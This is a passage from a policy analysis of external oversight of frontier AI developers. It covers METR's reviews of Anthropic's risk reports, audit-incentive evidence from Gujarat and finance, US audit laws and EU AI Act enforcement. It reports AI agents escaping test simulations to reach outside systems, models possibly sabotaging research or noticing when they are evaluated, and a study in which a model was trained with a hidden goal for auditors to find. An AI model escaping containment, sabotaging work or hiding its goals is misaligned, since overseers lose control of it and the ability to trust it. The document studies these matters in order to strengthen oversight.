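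METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report six days after receiving the draft review. The revisions let METR drop two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had traced the danger of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could produce them too. The other was that it hadn't said, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The doubts about evaluation awareness remained because settling them required new experiments.

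### May 2026: sixteen employees and a missing answer

The third review covered a different danger, that an AI system able to do the work of scientists might speed up research so much that dangerous abilities arrived before anyone was ready for them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the chance of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low, because the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

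The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All sixteen respondents would have chosen that answer if they had each put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low". Anthropic could still have reported, as it did, that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

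Anthropic reached even that result only after following up with five employees who had first given a more worrying answer. Three had thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted no one else, and reported that the five had either been judging an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

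The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic told employees at the top of the survey that their answers would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold had been reached, and the heading of the crucial table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own controlled trials that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them work. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

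Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. It had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed research up enormously without fully automating it. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from this evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluation of the model and because nobody had credibly reported in the months since the model's release that it was automating an important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue from an updated version of the review. It kept its objections to the survey's design because Anthropic couldn't fix those without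 running another survey.

### November 2026: had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. By August Anthropic was much closer to it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on AI that improves itself, that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

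In its public risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had substantially sped up its own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private report's central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

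A reader would hardly guess from "Not yet by a factor of 2" that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two, though the phrase is literally true of 1.97. In its November 5 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

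The same day, METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports, was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

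Employees gave much higher figures. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on this sort of evidence, and in this review it found the answers hard to interpret. Faster work also doesn't speed up AI progress proportionally. Redwood Research estimated that making people work four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

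METR cautioned that the acceleration may be smaller than it looks, because the benchmark index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also noted that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it is harder to accuse them of bias towards finding it.

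Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, concluded from it and from Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi). That depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speedup or only the part due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly under the threshold. The same calculation gives 2.6 with METR's high figure of 3, and about 1.2 with its low figure of 1.3. AI also helped somewhat in the earlier period, so its true contribution is probably larger than this calculation suggests. Cotra may well be right, but METR's public figures aren't enough to confirm it.

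Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. He linked those measures to the speed of AI progress, not to METR's findings. On September 12, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, so the published study can't have prompted that call.

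### A wrong conclusion and a badly supported one

METR's two criticisms of Anthropic call for different responses. In May, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion for inadequate reasons. In November, it thought Anthropic might have been wrong about the threshold but was right that the risk was low.

If a reviewer shows that a model is dangerous, the developer shouldn't release it. A wrong answer about a threshold matters even when the model is safe, because the threshold is meant to give early warning. A developer that wrongly reports that it hasn't crossed the threshold may put off security and monitoring that it will need for the next model. Such an error is a reason to bring those safeguards forward, but usually not to withdraw the current model.

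A badly supported conclusion is harder to deal with because nobody can tell at the time of release whether it is right. The sensible approach is to disregard the claims that failed review and estimate the probability of danger from the remaining evidence. In the worked example, this returns the probability to its starting value of 5%, so the release should wait. If the starting value had been 0.1%, a poor risk report would be embarrassing but would not be a reason to delay the release.

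By that standard, Anthropic hadn't justified its conclusion about automated research when it published that conclusion in February. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the faults critical if Anthropic hadn't supplied enough. So a block would probably have meant a short delay for a better survey and some further tests, which is far less disruptive than a ban.

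Even if Opus 4.6 turned out fine, it doesn't follow that a short delay would have been a false alarm. Part of the evidence that reassured METR existed only because Anthropic had released the model. A developer can't justify a release with the months of uneventful use that follow it, any more than NASA could justify a launch by the shuttle's safe return. Uneventful use is also weak evidence that a model isn't quietly sabotaging research inside the company. The survey would have looked just as reassuring for a model with a 40% chance of meeting the threshold, so the method was bound to fail as models got closer to it.

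METR found faults in every report it reviewed, so a rule that blocked a release for any fault would block every release. METR calls a fault critical only if it makes METR doubt the report's main conclusion after considering all the evidence, including its own. A rule that counted only critical faults would therefore pass a report that reached the right conclusion with very weak support. A regulator would need a separate rating of whether the developer's case was good enough on the evidence available before release.

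### What the developer still controls

Anthropic chose the questions for review. The two sabotage reports didn't try to cover other harms, such as helping novices make biological weapons. In May METR reviewed the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate automation in such fields. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" therefore covers far fewer risks than it seems to. For the acceleration study, Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information.

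Reviewers and developers settle some disputes in private correspondence that readers can't see. In March, METR became less concerned that Anthropic's training may have rewarded power-seeking after the company described its checks in more detail. Anthropic had disclosed that an automated scan had failed on 4% of its training environments, and that people had looked those over instead. METR may have been right to be satisfied, but an outside expert can't tell.

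For the March and May reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It didn't use either veto, and METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. In March, METR found that the five passages missing from Anthropic's public report made little difference to its conclusions. By November, redaction had become a bigger problem than the veto. METR submitted about 100 pages on acceleration, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

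McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one. It will apply more strongly as the stakes rise, because the evidence that best shows how fast AI research is moving is what rivals would most want.

Anthropic also decides whether its threshold has been crossed, so if METR disagrees, it can publish its view but can't trigger the safeguards. thezvi has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A congressional committee could then check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate, but it couldn't decide for Anthropic that the threshold had been crossed. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the state would probably struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken a rule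 that depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

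## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

METR and other evaluators that depend on developers' invitations have a reason to be lenient with those developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sums up what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters.

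A legal duty to undergo an external audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, would guarantee that some outsider gets access to the developer. But the rules now in law or before Congress mostly let the developer choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor that displeases its client could lose income as well as access.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond-rating business before 2008. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's models also gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, so the ratings alone can't show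 how much harm the payments did. An experiment in India can show the effect of such arrangements more clearly, because it changed who chose and paid the examiner at some factories but not others.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could order a plant to close, or could have its water and electricity cut off.

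Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose 233 of them at random for the new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. At the chosen plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the plant had no say.
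- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant in compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

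Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported fairly honestly at plants the researchers had assigned them to, but kept reporting falsely at plants that had hired them. So the false reports can't have come from poor equipment or lack of skill.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from a regulator that could now see how much they polluted. The auditors had no power over the plants, but honest measurements made the regulator's existing power a greater threat.

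Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks or the central pool. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment by the same team in Gujarat, in which extra inspections at randomly chosen plants did little to reduce pollution. The regulator reserved its serious penalties for extreme violators and already had a fair idea which plants those were. More evidence therefore helps most when it reveals violations that the regulator doesn't know about and is prepared to punish.

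### What would carry over to AI

AI evaluators probably have the same incentive as auditors of Indian factories to please clients who could hire them again. Assigning evaluators from outside would weaken that incentive. Central payment also looks easy to copy. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if the big developers controlled the pool, they could still favour lenient evaluators.

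Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same few pollutants. Only a handful of groups can examine a frontier developer, and they specialise. A lottery might send a biosecurity group to judge whether a model is secretly working against its developer. It might be better for an official to choose a group with the relevant expertise, although officials have their own reasons to prefer certain findings.

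Back-checks work only if a second measurement can show the first to be wrong, as it can for soot. In AI, a second team could catch invented or careless results by rerunning a sample of an auditor's tests. But the reruns would not reveal a blind spot in the method or a wrong estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so nobody could pay auditors for accuracy on those.

A licensing body could partly measure how well an auditor detects faults by planting known ones in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not inspect its internals or training data, failed. Even a team that finds planted faults may miss a real one that looks nothing like them.

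Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut a plant. Most AI auditors would be checking a developer against thresholds the developer wrote, without a regulator that had similar power. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so they only needed a reason to report it honestly, whereas an honest AI auditor may not know how dangerous a model is.

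### How often financial auditors miss a failing company

Financial auditing gives some idea of how well an established profession makes a harder judgement. An auditor with substantial doubt that a company can survive the coming year must include a going-concern warning in its report on the accounts. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, a research review by Carson, Fargher, Geiger and colleagues (2013), found that roughly 40% to 50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. It also found that some 80% to 90% of companies that received a warning were not bankrupt a year later.

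A 2024 British study found that auditors missed a larger share of failures. The Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield examined 250 listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and found that auditors had given no such warning in about three quarters of cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the countries' rules and definitions of failure differ.

Not every warning about a company that survived was a false alarm. A warning expresses doubt and doesn't predict bankruptcy, and some companies survive because the warning leads them to raise money or cut costs. A warning can also make a company fail by frightening lenders into pulling out. Still, as with the test in the worked example, a warning that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. A clean report deserves much less trust, since auditors with full access to the books and a century of practice so often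 give one to a company that is about to fail.

Client pressure explains part of this. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable audit reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, destroying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the United States created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their auditors. When the board's inspectors rechecked selected audits, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of those reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

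### Illinois: an audit of whether the developer keeps its rules

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the state's audit law, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Large frontier developers must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements.

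The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs no state licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. CNHI, a newspaper group, reports that the Republican leader in the state Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in an earlier, vaguer draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

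Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may make them read this material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, subject to rules on what it may remove, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and this part of the Illinois act gives them no right to demand the full one.

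So the auditor doesn't judge the danger. If the developer in the invented case had a framework that called for its one-in-ten test, and ran the test as described, an auditor could truthfully report compliance. The university's result of six in ten would affect that report only if the framework required the company to consider such evidence.

A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a developer skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. But the report could give the attorney general evidence for a case, and the law firm Cooley warns clients that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators". This risk gives developers a reason to fix problems before the audit, and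 also to prefer an auditor who writes as little as possible.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which could judge how dangerous an AI model is. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating organizations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. The organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the outcome. They must report yearly on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

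The bill was once stronger. According to BSA, a software industry association, amendments on August 24 removed a proposed state AI safety commission and a duty to write minimum standards, though BSA still called the plan premature. The amended bill gives developers one modest reason to hire a verifier. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This rewards a developer for having an audit, but not for acting on it.

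AB 1405 covers audits that check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer these audits. The rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not audit its own work. It also may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months.

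An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer within days of finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

The auditor gives its report to the company. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, send it to the state or act on a bad finding. The sanctions apply to auditors who break the rules. The agency can remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom has since moved some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports.

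The difference between the two states' conflict rules could matter. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built on it. Accenture has enough people to staff an audit, but it also has a good deal of business that depends on its relationship with Anthropic. Illinois bars only a "financial interest in the other party" and doesn't define the phrase, which could mean no more than owning shares. If Accenture applied to audit Anthropic there, its lawyers could argue that the partnership isn't a financial interest. It would be much harder to avoid disqualification in California, where the rule names business relationships.

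### Virginia's study and the federal bill

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, printed in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to examine whether the state should develop a framework for independent verifiers, and to report by November 1, 2026. The commission had to consider licensing only if it first recommended a framework. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a budget of $25,000 for the study. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027, but the act doesn't require one.

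The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, goes further than any of the state laws. It has two levels of examination. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, in wording close to that of the Illinois law. But they would have less freedom to write an easy framework, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, with each day counting separately, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

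The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge the danger under a test that accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A private firm would therefore estimate both the probability of harm and the harms and benefits that determine how high a probability is acceptable. CNHI reports that an industry lobbyist in Illinois objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations", an objection that fits the federal bill better.

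The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report or edit it before the department saw it. The verifier would also have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, which could be difficult for groups that rely on developers for free access to models.

Licensing gives the government some power over lenient verifiers. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The listed grounds for revocation do not include raising false alarms. Fear of losing its licence would therefore push a verifier towards listing every conceivable weakness, while the wish to keep its client would push it towards leniency. These pressures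 might balance, but the bill has no mechanism to ensure that they do.

The consequences for the developer are less settled, because the bill leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists an emergency power to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the verifier model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. A verifier could find a serious weakness long before disaster was imminent, when it would be cheapest to fix.

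In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote by the full House on a combined package. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. Illinois could then lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

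| Rule | Must a developer hire someone? | Does the examiner judge the danger? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No, only compliance | Publication with redactions; possible evidence for a lawsuit |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, if a developer chooses to hire a verifier | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | No | No, only compliance | Nothing automatic; the report goes to the company |
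| Virginia HB 797 | No | No examiner, only a study | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes, yearly | No, only compliance | Publication with redactions; possible fines and court orders for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes, continuously | Yes | Report goes straight to the government; Commerce Department would set rules on corrective action |

### The California recommendations and the evaluators' letter

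On November 18, 2026, four experts whom Newsom had asked for advice recommended making California's voluntary scheme compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names them as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They want the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also propose a power to order emergency shutdowns. State standards would let auditors measure a developer against more than its own framework.

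Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. The panel also asked California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, CalMatters reports. This suggestion comes closest to what Gujarat did, but it doesn't specify whether officials would use a lottery or choose auditors themselves. A government that wants a particular answer could pick an auditor likely to give it, so officials should have to publish their reasons if they depart from a lottery.

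The panel also proposes adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spending the proceeds on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. That might help university researchers run their own tests, but the companies would still be paying their auditors, and the surcharge would make a thorough audit more expensive. Paying auditors from a common fund would do more to make them independent.

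None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advances the discussion of independent evaluation.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control of their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to give several groups access at the same time, on the same terms as a company's own safety staff.

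Editorial control and payment are separate problems. An auditor paid from a neutral fund is of little use to outsiders if the developer can delete its main finding, and an auditor with full control of its text may still soften it to keep a client. Several evaluators help with both problems, because a developer can't easily drop one critic while others remain. They might also expose a false alarm faster, since a second group with the same access could check the finding. The signatories include people who would gain work from such standards, though they would also face more scrutiny.

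### Would compulsory audits become box-ticking?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that organisations do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. A company that invites METR in to find out what is wrong may tell it more than a company that is legally required to admit an assessor by a deadline. Bauer-Kahan fears that without legal requirements, companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong ones can prevent this.

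The Gujarat experiment suggests that both are partly right. Audits there had been compulsory for more than a decade when the experiment began, but they were a formality that produced false reports. They stayed compulsory throughout and became useful once the plants lost control of the auditors and someone started checking the auditors' work. This is evidence against relying on a mandate alone, but it doesn't support making audits voluntary, because a badly polluting plant would have been unlikely to volunteer for an honest one.

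AI audits face a subtler version of the problem. A compliance auditor tends to check what is easy to document, such as whether a committee met or the company published a form on time. A developer could score perfectly on these and still have a test that misses dangerous models. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would at least embarrass auditors whose checks were superficial. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues' policy guidelines would also have auditors examine incentives inside the company, which are more likely than the paperwork to reveal a reason to ignore a bad test result.

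The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, makes platforms respond to a bad finding without forcing them to follow the auditor's recommendations. When an audit is less than fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a report setting out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead. The regulator receives this report with the audit and can open a case. Illinois could add a similar duty to respond without asking auditors to judge the danger themselves.

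## Expert panels with a formal role

The EU has a panel of scientists who can send a warning straight to a regulator with the power to take a model off the market, whereas auditors in Illinois will report to the developers that hire them. On June 1, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members, most of whom work at universities, advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four levels of audit assurance.

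### From suspicion to restriction

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning that allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate a model. *Article 90* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives the grounds for an alert, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure:

1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's definition of a model with systemic risk, which carries heavier duties.
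2. More than half of all members must vote to send the alert, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives.
4. If the Office decides to act, it informs a board of member states' representatives. It can then use the Commission's powers over the developer.

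*Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information, and fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and to make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR got similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed.

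Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". These measures are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided it has preliminary grounds to think the developer has broken the Act. That condition could stop the Commission from using this emergency power if a model was dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule.

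The panel can issue an alert on suspicion alone, while stronger measures need stronger evidence. This makes sense because a mistaken investigation harms a developer much less than a mistaken ban. But under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert and does not have to. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. It could therefore close a unanimous alert within two weeks without explanation. The EU lacks the third of the four steps that an override needs, a rule that sets when the panel's evidence prevails over the Commission's own view.

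The Commission had not announced any alert from the panel by early December 2026. Its page on the panel, last updated on November 5, mentions a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, but no alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention publishing alerts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its full powers began, starting in August 2025. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

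### Voting on evidence that most members can't read

The panel has no direct right to a developer's secrets. A member appointed by the Commission to lead a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information, but only if a third of the panel backs the request. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the lead member and up to two contributors can read any information the Office obtains, so the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence.

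Panel members who start an alert themselves would be unpaid, because the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They also couldn't ask for a developer's data unless the Commission had appointed one of them to lead the task.

Public evidence may sometimes be enough, even if the panel has learned nothing from the developer. The university group in the invented case could send its result of six in ten to any panel member, who could put it in a draft alert. Three members can also ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outsiders, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. The panel would then pass on evidence that might otherwise never reach a regulator.

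### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission can investigate without an alert, and it began doing so after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. About ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on security, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

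On November 6 the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a public software library.

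KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

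It's hard to credit the panel with much of the AI Office's questioning. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office was acting on the panel's advice when it sent its questions, but the first went out about six weeks before the panel's special meeting. The panel may have helped with the questions sent in November.

Any proceedings will face a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers them. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that limit applies here. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and these tests were supposed to stay inside a simulation.

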